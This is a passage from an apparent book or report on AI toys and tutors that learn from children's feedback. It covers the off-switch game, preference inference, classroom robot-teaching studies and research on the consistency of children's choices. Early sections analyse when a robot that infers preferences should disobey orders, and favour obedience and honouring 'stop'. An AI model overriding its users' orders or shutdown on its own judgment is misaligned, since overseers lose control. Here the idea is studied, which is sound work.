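A robot that always obeys can do no better than its orders, but one that infers preferences can, because it considers the latest order along with all the earlier ones and can notice a mistaken order that doesn't fit the others. Milli and colleagues also prove that a robot with the right model of the person should obey every order only if that person never makes a mistake.

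Suppose a girl and her little brother each have a toy robot that can stay near or hang back, and each child prefers it to hang back by one point. Let β be 0.5 for the girl and 2 for her brother. Then the chance that a correction asks for the right thing is

girl: 1 / (1 + exp(−1/0.5)) = 88%

brother: 1 / (1 + exp(−1/2)) = 62%

Suppose each robot knows the size of the preference but not its direction, and starts out treating both directions as equally likely. When the girl tells her robot to back off, the odds that she wants distance rise by a factor of 88/12, or about 7.4. When her brother tells his robot the same thing, the odds that he wants distance rise by a factor of only about 1.65. The factors from separate corrections multiply, and 1.65 to the fourth power is about 7.4, so one correction from the girl carries as much evidence as four from her brother. In general, a correction's weight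 is proportional to 1/β.

The brother's four corrections have to agree, however, because each correction that points the other way cancels one of them. He will typically get ten out of sixteen right and six wrong, or four more right than wrong. His robot may therefore need about sixteen corrections to learn what the girl's robot learns from one.

His robot also has more to gain from learning. If it always follows the latest correction, it loses a point whenever that correction is a slip, which averages 0.38 points per decision, compared with 0.12 for the girl's robot. With two options and no earlier information, the best guess is the option the child has chosen in most corrections. The table shows how many points per decision a robot gains on average by following this majority instead of the latest correction.

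| Corrections received | Girl (β = 0.5) | Brother (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| No limit | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features. The robot's advantage over an obedient one was eventually larger when the person's orders were less reliable, but it took longer to appear. A small child who loses interest in a toy after playing with it twice will stop before that advantage appears.

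The weight 1/β describes how informative a correction is, and a designer should not confuse this with how much the child matters. If the robot frightens the brother, his fear counts in full however clumsily he presses the button. Consistent corrections do not show that a child understands the consequences, either. The nine-year-old who rejected all forty hard exercises would fail Scarman's test if she did not know what giving up fractions might lead to. Adults who want her say to depend on her understanding have to assess that understanding separately.

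### Reasons the adults left out

Suppose the designers of a reading tutor assume that children want to read faster and understand more, and that hearing the text aloud helps with both. An eight-year-old boy keeps telling the tutor to turn its voice off because the speaker makes his hearing aid whistle. A tutor that acts only on inferred preferences will keep the voice on however often he repeats the order, because no weighting of speed and understanding makes silence the best option.

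Milli and colleagues tested this kind of error by leaving out features that the simulated person cared about. The robots disobeyed more often than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had obeyed every order. Adding irrelevant features made the robots more obedient than they needed to be, but they still outperformed blindly obedient ones. The researchers therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few, and to make robots err towards obedience while models of people remain imperfect.

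It also proposes a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys everything for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulation. For each order, it works out what it would have done if that order had been its first. A robot with a good model should nearly always agree with a first order, because it has almost nothing else to go on. If it often disagrees, its model probably lacks something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, robots with this check did better than those without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing. The boy's tutor would leave its voice off, and an adult could then ask him why he wanted that.

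Adults who weight children's feedback by age are especially likely to make the tutor's mistake. If they expect an eight-year-old to be careless, they can blame carelessness for any order they don't understand. But careless orders should vary, and the boy keeps giving the same one. When a child repeats a puzzling order, designers should consider whether their model is wrong before deciding that the child is.

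Obeying children has its own risks, as with the girl who always wants her tutor to give her the answer. The advice to err towards obedience is safer to follow when a child tells a system to stop doing something.

### "Stop" and "more"

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide. They allow the person's reliability to vary with the situation. For instance, a child might almost always let a good activity continue but often fail to stop a bad one. A single value of β cannot represent this, because it makes stopping a good activity as likely as failing to stop a bad one when the stakes are equal.

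Suppose a companion toy could start another round of a game at bedtime. There is an 80% chance that the round would be good for the girl, worth 1 point, and a 20% chance that it would leave her overtired, worth minus 4 points. She says "more" to 95% of the good rounds and 90% of the bad ones. When she says "more", the chance that the round is good rises only from 80% to 81%, so the expected benefit stays close to zero. When she says "stop", the chance falls to 67%, and playing on would be worth an average of minus two-thirds of a point. The toy should stop when she tells it to, but her parents can reasonably limit how often it plays another round when she says "more".

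This example favours heeding the child's refusal because she rarely says "stop", which makes it informative when she does, and because she loses little when a game ends. Neither reason applies to a girl who says "stop" to fractions every afternoon. Her refusals are as routine as the first child's requests for more, and she may lose a good deal if the tutor never mentions fractions again.

A tutor can deal with this by treating a request to stop as applying only to the current exercise. It would end the exercise as soon as she asked, without learning to avoid fractions in future, and her teacher could discuss it with her the next day. Similarly, when a child in hospital refuses a tablet, staff talk to her about it rather than force her to swallow it.

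Designers would also have to look past the wording of a request. A child who says "stop giving me hard ones" is asking for easy ones, and a child who says "don't turn off" is asking for more. A better test is whether granting the request would mean less contact, pressure or recording. Silence should not count as a request for more, because under the research definition of assent, a child who just keeps playing has not agreed to anything.

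### Different weights for different subjects

To give a child more say on some subjects than on others, an AI system would weight her approval differently for each subject. The weight could be close to 1 for how far away a toy stays from her or which jokes it tells, even when she is six. It might be low at nine for whether a tutor teaches fractions, and much higher at 15, when she is choosing what to study. It would be zero for whether a toy may suggest jumping off a roof.

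On some subjects, a child's wish for privacy might deserve heavy weight from an early age. The 1980 guidance kept consultations confidential partly because some girls would otherwise not seek advice. A 14-year-old who asks a chatbot about her health could have a similar reason for not wanting her parents to read the conversation, and that wish should count for more than her wish to skip algebra.

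This fits well with Scarman's focus on the particular decision, but many settings belong to more than one subject. The timing of a tutor's hints, for example, affects both how pleasant a lesson is and how much the child learns. Children's approval will largely determine the timing if a company classes it as style, while adults will decide it if the company classes it as teaching. A company that profits from long sessions has a reason to define style broadly.

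Sorting decisions by their consequences would leave less room for this. A child could decide anything that mainly affects her and is easy to undo, while adults kept more control over choices that last or affect other people. She could try early hints for a week and see how she did when working on paper, but would need a teacher's agreement to keep them all year. Training a shared model affects people the child has never met, so her approval alone should not decide it, whatever the subject.

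### Does grading require more surveillance?

Matching a child's say to her understanding requires finding out how much she understands. A company could treat this as a reason to log every mistaken tap, test her reasoning, guess her age from her voice and keep the results for years. If the graded approach required all that, many parents would sensibly prefer a single age cutoff.

Much of this requires no information about the child. A toy can obey "stop" from anyone, and can let whoever is playing with it choose the distance. It also doesn't always need an estimate of how noisy its user is. In the example of the brother and sister, following the majority of corrections did not involve β. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that a robot choosing the preferences that best explain one person's orders will take the same actions whatever value of β it assumes.

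This seems to conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that a wrong β can seriously impair learning, but the proof covers only a robot that starts with no beliefs about the person's preferences and assumes one noise level throughout. The noise level matters if the robot starts with such beliefs, because it must then decide how far a new order should change them. It also matters if a designer pools feedback from children with different noise levels. A toy that learns one girl's preferred distance therefore doesn't need to measure her noise level, but a company that builds a shared reward model has to account for differences between children. It could estimate typical noise levels for each age group from a small study of volunteers, without measuring its other users.

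When a child's ability does matter, a rough estimate may be enough. US review boards can judge capacity for all the children in a study together instead of testing each one. A parent could set a toy to an age band without giving the company a date of birth. The band would be wrong for some children, probably quite often for self-control, so a parent or teacher should be able to change it.

More serious decisions call for something closer to a Gillick assessment, in which a doctor talks to a child about a single choice and does not need a record of her past mistakes. A teacher could do the same when a 14-year-old wants her AI tutor to drop a subject, or to let the company that makes it train on her essays. These conversations take time, so schools would have to save them for choices that are hard to undo.

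## How accurate children's feedback is

How much children's corrections should count depends partly on how often they are right. Researchers can measure this only when they already know the right answer, so most of the evidence comes from lessons in which a child teaches a robot. *Teachable Robots for Education* (Tarakli, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Sheffield Hallam University, describes an unusually direct test in which 8- and 9-year-olds marked the French of a small humanoid robot called JD.

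### Marking a robot's French

The 58 children came from two classes at one British primary school. A week beforehand, they practised with the feedback buttons by teaching the robot the French names of fruit. Two days beforehand, their teachers gave a lesson on the material. In the vocabulary game, the robot had to choose between three French translations of words such as "hand" and "eye". In the grammar game, it had to say whether a noun was feminine, masculine or plural from the word before it, such as *la*, *un* or *des*.

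The robot began by guessing. In each of 15 rounds, the child pressed a button to mark the robot's answer correct or incorrect, and could open a help panel first. Each child taught the robot in one game and practised the other game alone on a tablet.

Tarakli analysed the results of 53 children, after excluding one who scored zero on the first test and others because of technical faults or mistyped ID codes. The children correctly marked 89% of the robot's answers in vocabulary and 74% in grammar. Different children did each subject, so part of the gap may come from differences between the children. Still, grammar seems to have been harder. The typical child had stopped opening the help panel by the last five rounds of vocabulary, but use of the panel didn't drop significantly in grammar.

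The 74% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a child who knew no French could be right in about 67% of rounds by pressing "incorrect" every time. A robot that never gets any praise keeps working through its three options, two of which are wrong. She would be right in half the rounds if she tossed a coin, and in only about a third if she pressed "correct" every time.

Children also differed widely in accuracy. In grammar, the standard deviation was 29 percentage points. If every child had been 74% accurate, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of only about 11 points over 15 rounds. Some children must therefore have marked nearly everything accurately, while others did little better than guessing, or worse. In vocabulary, the standard deviation was 13 points, compared with about 8 expected from chance.

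### What the children learned

Marking a robot's answers might help a child even if the robot learns very little. Vocabulary tests two weeks after the session supported this. Children who had taught the robot scored 0.9 points higher than before the session, while those who had practised alone scored 1.7 points lower. The difference is statistically significant but imprecise. Tarakli labels the spread of these scores as standard errors, but the figures fit the significance test only if they are standard deviations. If they are, the true advantage could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 5 points.

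The two groups did not differ significantly straight after either game, or in grammar two weeks later. Tarakli, Vinanzi and colleagues (2025) report the same study in *Robots and Children that Learn Together*. They say in the abstract that the retention benefit was especially clear in grammar, but their results show a significant benefit only in vocabulary.

Among children who taught the robot, those who started with low scores improved most, by a median of 4 points in vocabulary and 5 in grammar, while the median for high scorers was zero. Tarakli points out that high scorers had less room to improve, but the pattern did not appear among children who used the tablet alone. In grammar, children who spent longer on the help panel while teaching tended to remember more. Checking an answer before marking it may help a child learn it, or conscientious children may both check more and remember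 more.

These results come from one school, one age group and one subject. Tarakli also did not compare the robot with a scripted one. A robot that only appeared to learn from the children might have taught them just as much French, so the results do not show that the robot had to learn from their feedback for them to benefit.

### How the robot used the marks

JD used a simple version of the method behind Nexi, the wheeled robot that Knox and colleagues trained with two buttons. It kept a score for every possible answer to every question, and gave whichever answer had the highest score. After each mark, it updated the score of the answer it had just given:

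Q ← Q + α(h − Q)

Q is the score for giving that answer to that question, and it starts at zero. The arrow means the value on the right replaces the old score. The child's mark, h, is +1 for "correct" and −1 for "incorrect". The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the score moves towards the latest mark.

Suppose α is 0.5 and a child twice marks a right answer as correct. The answer's score rises from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. If she then presses the wrong button, the score falls to −0.125, and the robot will probably try something else next time. With α at 0.1, the score would rise from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.19, and the same mistake would lower it only to 0.071. A small α makes the robot less sensitive to single mistakes but slower to learn.

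Over many rounds, each score hovers around the average mark for that answer. Let p be the chance that a child marks any answer accurately, and suppose that her mistakes are random. A right answer then gets +1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, which averages 2p − 1. A wrong answer averages the same amount below zero. The gap between them is therefore

gap = 2(2p − 1)

If every answer is marked correctly, the gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers is 2. It shrinks to 1.56 at 89% accuracy and 0.96 at 74%. It reaches zero only at 50%, and below that the robot learns to prefer wrong answers.

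JD had little time to benefit from this. Fifteen rounds allow three marks for each of the five vocabulary words, and two or three for each of the six grammar words. That is just enough if the teacher makes no mistakes, since two rejected guesses leave only one option. A single mistake can easily leave the robot with a wrong answer at the end of the session.

Combining several children's marks would improve accuracy. If five children judge the same answer independently, each with a 74% chance of being right, the majority is right about 89% of the time. If each has an 89% chance, the majority is right about 99% of the time.

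### Errors that do not average out

These calculations depend on mistakes being random and independent, but the same 74% could arise in other ways. For example, three-quarters of the children might have understood French gender and marked 89% of answers accurately, while the rest had it backwards and marked only 29% accurately. Asking one child the same thing five times would then help very little. The majority of her five marks would be right 99% of the time if she understood gender but only 15% of the time if she had it backwards, so average accuracy would rise only from 74% to 78%.

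Perhaps most of the children were instead confused about the same word. If they were 83% accurate on five of the grammar words but 29% accurate on *des*, the overall figure would again be 74%. In that case, asking more children would make the majority answer on *des* less accurate. A majority of five would be right about 15% of the time and a majority of 25 only about 1% of the time, so a company with a million young users would get the wrong answer and be very confident in it.

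Accuracy varied widely between children in the grammar game, which suggests that at least some of the mistakes came from particular children being confused. A single difficult word would have lowered everyone's accuracy by a similar amount. A designer could tell confused children from difficult words by breaking the mistakes down by child and by question. Children who have grammatical gender backwards need another lesson before anyone uses their marks. If most of the class is wrong about *des*, an adult should supply the answer.

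### Other robots and their teachers

Children were much more accurate with Kaspar, a child-sized humanoid robot. In *A Novel Reinforcement-Based Paradigm for Children to Teach the Humanoid Kaspar Robot*, Zaraki, Khamassi and colleagues (2019) had 39 children, nine of them autistic, teach the robot the names of animal toys. Kaspar, which was already able to point at the toys, pointed at one and guessed which of six animals it was. The children, in small groups, took turns pressing a green button if the guess was right and a red one if it was wrong.

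The children gave the wrong signal in only 6 of 314 trials, an accuracy of 98%, and the robot learned every name within seven guesses. The task was far easier than French grammar, since most seven-year-olds can tell a pig from an elephant. An adult also helped by often repeating the robot's guess aloud, and the other children helped too.

This help could also spread mistakes. In one session, Kaspar asked whether a toy cat was a tiger. One child saw the stripes on its back and said yes, the child with the buttons repeated the answer and pressed green, and the adult agreed. Counting these as three independent judgements would have overstated the support for a wrong answer. The adult and the first child soon changed their minds, but Kaspar had already registered the green press, so it guessed "tiger" again and sounded more confident. A single press of the red button then made it guess "elephant"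 instead.

Some errors were accidental button presses, because the key fob that held the buttons was so small. For the autistic children, Zaraki and colleagues replaced the fob with two large buttons on a box, and added a beep so that children knew the robot had received their answer.

In CoWriter, a Swiss handwriting project, children corrected a robot by showing it what to do. Hood, Lemaignan and Dillenbourg (2015), in *When Children Teach a Robot to Write*, programmed a humanoid robot to trace badly formed letters in the air as the letters appeared on a tablet. A child then wrote a better version of a letter, and the robot tried again. The program described each letter with ten numbers, one of which roughly captured its width, and moved them towards the numbers for the child's version using the same kind of rule as JD. With α at 0.5, each demonstration halved the remaining difference,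 so four identical demonstrations would remove about 94% of it.

In the longer of two early trials, 21 children aged 7 and 8 gave the robot 152 demonstrations. The children, who were the only judges, ended up satisfied with its writing. But the rule moves the robot's letter towards the child's letter rather than a correct one. A wobbly demonstration can improve the robot's letter if the robot's is worse, but if a child always leaves the loop of her "g" open, the robot will learn to do the same.

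Combining good demonstrations can also give a bad result. Hood and colleagues show the robot writing a poor "e" as it changes from one style to another, because a letter halfway between two readable ones may not be readable. The same could happen if a company averaged many children's handwriting, even if none of the children had made a mistake.

The learning rate also has to suit the child. Jacq, Lemaignan and colleagues explain in *Building Successful Long Child-Robot Interactions in a Learning Context* that a robot that learns too fast gives the child no chance to practise, while one that learns too slowly may make her doubt that she can teach it. These considerations are mostly unrelated to which rate best filters out her mistakes.

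In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019), an adult taught the robot instead of a child. Children aged 8 to 10 played a game about what animals eat, while a robot tutor could offer hints and encouragement. During 25 sessions, each with a different child, the robot suggested actions to the adult, who used a tablet to approve them, cancel them or choose others. If she did nothing, the robot carried out its suggestion after a short delay. It then tutored another 25 children without her. A third group of 25 played with a robot that explained the game but gave no help.

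The robot learned to time its actions much as she had, though it used some more often and others less often. Children with either version of the active tutor discovered more correct pairs of animals and food than those with the passive robot. Tests before and after the game did not show that they had learned more.

The adult's feedback did not always match her opinions either. The suggestions came too quickly for her to judge, and she wrote in her diary, "I'm dismissing robot's suggestion more than I actually want to". Even late in the study, she tended to cancel suggestions she thought were good. If the designers had treated every cancellation as disapproval, they would have misunderstood her. Adults' feedback also needs checking, and children's mistakes seem less unusual when compared with hers.

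| Robot | Who taught it | What it learned | How well |
|---|---|---|---|
| JD (Tarakli) | Children aged 8 and 9, one at a time | French words or grammar | Children marked 89% of vocabulary answers and 74% of grammar answers accurately |
| Kaspar (Zaraki and colleagues) | Children in groups, with an adult's help | Names of toy animals | Children gave the right signal 98% of the time, and the robot learned every name |
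| CoWriter (Hood and colleagues) | Children aged 6 to 8 | Shapes of letters | Well enough to satisfy the children |
| Tutor robot (Senft and colleagues) | One adult, while children played | When to give hints and encouragement | Similar timing to the adult's, but no extra learning for the children |

### Leaning towards yes

Five of the six wrong signals Kaspar received were approvals of wrong guesses. That may be a coincidence. If mistakes in both directions were equally likely, at least five of the six would be approvals about one time in nine. But there are other reasons to suspect that children approve too readily.

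Heather Fritzley and Kang Lee asked children aged 2 to 5 yes-or-no questions about familiar and unfamiliar objects, and reported in 2003 that two-year-olds consistently leaned towards "yes". Four- and five-year-olds did not when they understood the question, but they leaned towards "no" when it made no sense to them. A toy that asks a toddler "Did you like that?" will therefore learn very little from the answer. The problem should be smaller for children of the age Tarakli studied, though an eight-year-old may still press "correct" to be kind to a robot.

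A bias towards approval can do more damage than random mistakes. If a child always pressed "correct", JD would keep whatever answer it guessed first, and two-thirds of its answers would stay wrong however long she taught it. A child who makes occasional random mistakes will eventually reject a wrong answer and prompt JD to try another.

A single accuracy figure can also hide a child's tendency to approve wrong answers. Suppose a girl approves 98% of right answers but also 40% of wrong ones. While the robot is guessing among three options, she marks about 73% of its answers correctly. Once the robot is right nine times in ten, her accuracy rises to 94%, although she is no better at spotting mistakes. Designers need to measure separately how often a child approves right answers and wrong ones. They could do this by having a robot occasionally call a cat a dog, if they are sure the child knows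 the difference.

Rating scales have a related problem, called a ceiling effect. If a child gives a good game five stars out of five, she can't show that she likes the next one better. In Tarakli's study, average enjoyment was between 4.2 and 4.3 stars in both games, with or without the robot, and Tarakli accepts that the scale may not have been sensitive enough to detect differences. Janet Read and Stuart MacFarlane found that younger children tended to choose "brilliant" for almost everything on the Smileyometer, a row of five faces from "awful" to "brilliant". Because children seldom picked the unhappy faces, Lynne Hall and colleagues proposed a scale in 2016 on which all five faces smile, some more broadly than others.

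Asking a child to choose between two things avoids ceiling effects, but the order of the options can affect the answer. Emily Sumner and colleagues reported in 2019 that toddlers who answered spoken either-or questions picked the second option about 85% of the time. Designers can vary the order across many questions so that this bias doesn't favour one option, but most of the toddlers' answers would still be weak evidence of what they wanted.

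People also use praise for purposes the designer did not intend. In Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal's *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, 18 people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake by sending it positive or negative rewards. On average, almost 70% of the rewards were positive, and most participants gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was doing the task properly. Some said they thought Sophie would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have stopped criticizing Sophie because it did not visibly react.

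Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray while it was still on the shelf, apparently to tell Sophie to use it next. The program treated this as praise for what had already happened. The participants knew what they wanted and pressed the button deliberately, so it was the designers who were wrong about what a reward meant.

The same confusion could easily arise with children, though the study was not about them. In *Learning by Teaching a Robot* (Lemaignan, Jacq and colleagues, 2016), eight children at a French clinic used thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to judge the improvement in a robot's handwriting. A child might reasonably give a thumbs-up to an ugly "6" because the last one was worse. If the program treated that as "correct", the robot would stop improving, even though the child meant to encourage it to continue.

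### Right answers and matters of taste

Anyone with an answer key can check a child's marks in French grammar, but there is no answer key for how close a toy robot should come to a six-year-old or whether its jokes are funny. If 74% of children like a joke, the other 26% are not wrong. Taking the majority opinion of five children would only make the robot better at predicting what most children like.

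The classroom studies provide only limited evidence about setting a system's objective. Tarakli could measure accuracy because adults already knew what the robot should say, and they could have programmed it with the right answers in a few minutes. The children's feedback was useful mainly because giving it might help them learn. Designers need children's feedback more on matters of taste, where they have no answer to look up and so cannot calculate how accurate the feedback is.

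Many tasks involve both correctness and preference. A teacher can say whether a handwritten "g" is legible, but not whether a child ought to prefer a round one to a narrow one. Lemaignan and colleagues could measure how far a letter or number was from a standard shape, but they let a five-year-old they call Thomas decide when the robot's "6" was good enough, which he did after eight demonstrations. This is sensible for a robot meant to give Thomas practice, but if the robot were going to teach other children to write, an adult should check the "6" first.

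Children can still make some kinds of mistake in matters of taste. A girl may press the wrong button, misunderstand what it does, or react to something else in the room. A calibration test like that of Ghosal and colleagues, in which the toy maker already knows the goal, would help detect the first two mistakes. If she passes, her later presses are probably deliberate, and an adult who thinks the robot has stopped too far away has no grounds for marking them wrong.

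## Whether children's preferences are consistent, lasting and their own

Even when a six-year-old presses a toy robot's button on purpose, her presses can be a poor guide to where it should stop next month. She might want it close on Monday and far away on Tuesday for no apparent reason. She might outgrow the preference, or she might have picked it up from the robot. Designers who use her presses to learn what she wants usually assume that her preferences are consistent, lasting and her own.

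### Do the choices fit together?

Economists can check whether a child's choices are consistent, even though they can't call her tastes wrong. *What Does It Mean to Choose Rationally?* (2020), an article for young readers, gives the example of a child who picks an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. Nobody can tell from these choices which fruit she likes best, and whoever asks the questions can decide what she eats by changing their order. If she first chooses between the banana and the cherry, and then between the winner and the apple, she ends up with the apple. If she starts with the apple and the banana, she ends up with the cherry. A company could steer her in the same way by deciding which two stories its app offers first.

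In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) tested whether children's choices obey a more general rule, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). A person's choices obey it if one fixed ranking could explain them all, assuming she always prefers more food to less.

Suppose one page offers a girl either three bags of chips and two boxes of juice, or two bags and four boxes, and she circles the first. She must then like three bags and two boxes better than two bags and three boxes, which is the rejected option with one box fewer. On another page, she picks two bags and three boxes over four bags and two boxes. By the same reasoning, she must like two bags and three boxes better than three bags and two boxes. Her choices contradict each other, although neither page asked her to compare those two bundles directly.

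In the experiment, each of 11 pages listed between three and seven bundles. The children had 30 seconds per page to circle their favourite, then went through all the pages again and could change their minds. The researchers then picked one page and gave each child the bundle she had circled on it.

| Group | Average number of choices that broke the rule | Share who never broke it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 second graders (about 7) | 4.3 | 26% |
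| 42 sixth graders (about 11) | 2.1 | 62% |
| 55 undergraduates (about 21) | 2.0 | 65% |
| Simulated random choice | 8.3 to 8.9 | 2% |

Most of the second graders' contradictions were also small. Harbaugh and colleagues calculated that second graders' contradictory choices wasted 7% of an imaginary budget, compared with 6% for undergraduates and between 25% and 35% for random choice.

Harbaugh and colleagues warn against concluding that only 26% of second graders can choose rationally, because children who passed this test might fail a harder one. They also make no claim about choices that involve time or uncertainty. A girl who decides whether her tutor should give hints makes such a choice, because she enjoys the help now and finds out later how it affected her reading.

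Passing the test does not prove that the choices show what someone likes, either. The researchers first tried it on economics graduate students and professors, most of whom picked the most lopsided bundle on each page because they knew this would keep them consistent. A bored child who circled the top line all 11 times would also have had a perfect score, because the pages always listed the bundle with the most juice first.

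### Harder tests

Sixth graders seem to choose less like adults when the options are more complicated. Bruyneel, Cherchye and colleagues (2012), in *Are the smart kids more rational?*, had 100 children choose nine times among seven mixtures of grapes, mandarins and letter-shaped biscuits. The share who never contradicted themselves was 31% in kindergarten, 48% in third grade and 53% in sixth grade. In a similar experiment, 92% of undergraduates were consistent, while someone choosing at random would be consistent about 13% of the time. Bruyneel and colleagues suspect that sixth graders fell short of adults because there were three foods to weigh instead of two. An AI tutor's explanations vary in more than three ways, so designers should probably expect an 11-year-old's ratings of them to be less consistent than her choices between chips and juice.

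Young children may contradict themselves partly because they overlook things. In *Exploring Choice Errors in Children*, Caliari, Dardanoni and colleagues (2024) studied 676 primary school pupils in and around Naples. Each child chose from every possible set of two, three or four pencils, and then did the same with pens. The share of children whose choices were fully consistent rose from 14% in first grade to 47% in fifth.

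Caliari and colleagues fitted a model to these choices in which a child notices each option with some probability and picks her favourite of those she notices. At the school in the poorest district, the estimated probability of noticing each pencil rose from 0.67 in first grade to 0.92 in fifth. Under this model, a first grader there who was shown two pencils on the screen would pick her favourite about 75% of the time (0.67 / (1 − 0.33²), assuming she notices at least one).

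This matters for reward models because overlooking an option is different from the random slips that the usual choice formula describes. Under the formula, a child rarely picks something she likes much less than the alternative. In the Naples model, she misses a pencil she adores as often as one she slightly prefers. With β at 1, a reward model fitted to her picks would score either pencil about 1.1 points above the alternative, so it would badly understate her strongest preferences. More picks would not fix this, and a designer would do better to show fewer options at once and check that she had looked at all of them.

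Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2019), in *The development of consistent decision-making across economic domains*, asked children aged 5 to 11 to choose between pairs of toys, pairs of lotteries, and ways of sharing with someone else. With toys, the 5-year-olds knew which they liked most and least but contradicted themselves about the rest. By 11, the children were about as consistent as adults. With sharing, children gradually learned which option they liked most, while with lotteries they learned which they liked least. A toy maker could reasonably trust a 5-year-old's choice of favourite and least favourite games but ignore how she ranks the rest.

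Practice may make children's choices more consistent. List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, gave the chips-and-juice test to people aged 6 to 18 at an American shopping mall. Of those who had come to trade sports cards, 66% were fully consistent, compared with 34% of those there for other reasons. Traders might have been more careful choosers to begin with, so the researchers gave some of the non-traders about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia and tested people again seven months later. Those who had gone on to trade averaged 2.85 violations. Non-traders who received no cards and stayed out of the market averaged 3.78, but the difference could be due to chance. After further statistical adjustments, List and Millimet conclude that trading makes children more consistent.

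If the researchers are right, their study offers some support for the idea that children learn to make choices through practice, at least when they soon find out what they gave up, as a boy does when he trades away a good card.

An easier way to get better choices is to let children revise them. The second graders in the chips-and-juice experiment changed two of their 11 choices on average. Among children who started with similar numbers of contradictions, those who changed more choices tended to end with fewer contradictions. A toy could ask "Is that still the one you want?" before it stores a preference.

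None of these tests would catch a consistent mistake, such as the one the nine-year-old may have made in refusing all forty hard exercises.

### How long preferences last

Psychologists usually study this by giving the same children the same questionnaire some years apart and calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 1 if the children stay in exactly the same order (from most to least outgoing, say) and 0 if the old order doesn't help predict the new one. At a correlation of 0.45, a child in the upper half of the group has about a 65% chance of still being there at the second test, compared with 50% by chance, if scores follow a bell curve.

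In early adolescence, people's scores on a personality trait typically have a correlation of about 0.45 with their later scores. *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity* followed Spanish adolescents from age 12 to 15 and found correlations between 0.42 and 0.50 for five broad traits. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 longitudinal studies in 2000 and estimated that the correlation over about seven years rises from 0.31 in childhood to 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age 30. The true correlations are somewhat higher because questionnaires measure personality imperfectly.

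A correlation can also miss a change that happens to nearly everyone. The Spanish adolescents' average conscientiousness score fell from 82 to 71 points in those three years, although the correlation for that trait was 0.45. An AI study planner that assumed 15-year-olds liked order as much as they had at 12 could be wrong about most of the class, even if most of the tidiest pupils at 12 were still among the tidiest.

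Values, such as caring about helping people or being successful, seem to settle during primary school. Scholz-Kuhn, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom*, review research that found that 5-year-olds had a meaningful understanding of values, that children became more consistent about them until about 9, and that the importance they gave each value was fairly stable by 10. *Middle childhood development in personal values* tested 298 children four times, once a year from about age 7, and found that their values were more stable as they got older and less stable over longer gaps between tests.

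Teenagers' values are not much less stable than adults'. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* compared teenagers' values three years apart and found correlations from 0.30, for wanting to act independently, to 0.56, for following rules. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* found an average correlation of about 0.53 over three years and 0.44 over twelve. The questionnaires differed, so the comparison is rough. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* reports somewhat higher correlations for Germans from their late twenties on, between 0.54 and 0.67 for openness to change over intervals of three and a half years. If a company thinks teenagers' values change too much to record, the same may be true of adults' values.

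Contradictions may also predict change. According to *Value incoherence precedes value change*, young people whose values do not fit together well are more likely to rearrange them later. *Development of Intra-Individual Value Structures in Middle-Childhood* found that children's values fitted together better at 9 and 10 than before or after, so coherence does not increase steadily with age.

In a 2005 review of longitudinal studies of people aged 12 to 40, Douglas Low and colleagues reported that interests in kinds of work became no more stable during most of adolescence, then became much more stable in the college years. A 13-year-old's enthusiasm for marine biology may be sincere, but her school should be cautious about letting an AI tutor drop all her other subjects.

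Some food preferences form early and last. Jean Skinner and colleagues followed 70 American children from the age of two or three to eight, and reported in 2002 that the number of foods the children liked hardly changed. *The Development of Appetite* found that children's eating traits, including fussiness, tended to persist between tests. These are general habits, and a fussy child can still stop liking a particular food within a week.

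There is less evidence on patience. Sutter, Zoller and Glätzle-Rützler (2018) conclude in their review, *Economic Behavior of Children and Adolescents*, that adolescents are more patient than young children, but nearly all the studies compared different children of different ages. One exception followed children from Walter Mischel's experiments, in which four-year-olds could eat one treat at once or wait for two. B. J. Casey and colleagues tested 59 of them some forty years later. Those who had been bad at waiting, and had also reported poor self-control as young adults, still found it harder to hold back a response to a happy face. A child's patience relative to her classmates may therefore stay the same for decades while all of them become more patient. A tutor should not treat a six-year-old's wish for instant answers as a permanent fact about her.

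### Asking a child what she will want later

Children under about five probably can't tell a designer whether their preferences will last. In *Preschoolers' current desires warp their choices for the future*, Atance and Meltzoff (2006) gave salty pretzels to some of 48 children aged 3 to 5, then asked all of them what they would like tomorrow. Children who had not eaten pretzels overwhelmingly wanted pretzels. Those who had eaten them tended to choose water, as if they would still be thirsty the next day.

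Lee and Atance (2016), in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Children's Reasoning about Future Preferences*, showed 3- and 4-year-olds five pairs of items, such as Kool-Aid and coffee, or Play-Doh and crossword puzzles, and asked which item in each pair they would like best when they were grown up. The children chose the adult item only 18% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Other children, who answered the same question about an unfamiliar child, chose it 63% or 64% of the time. In an earlier study with the same task, 5-year-olds answered nearly every question correctly, even about themselves.

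The children scored so far below chance that they were probably reporting what they liked that day, although the scoring assumes that grown-ups prefer coffee to Kool-Aid, and a child who insists that she will always love Play-Doh may turn out to be right. Children do not always do better when they predict what somebody else will want. In *What will you want tomorrow?*, preschoolers who watched a thirsty adult predicted that she would want water the next day too, while adults who saw the same thing correctly predicted crisps.

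Adults make a milder version of this mistake about themselves. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They reported in 2013 that people of every age thought they had changed a lot in the past ten years but would change little in the next ten.

### What a system could safely remember

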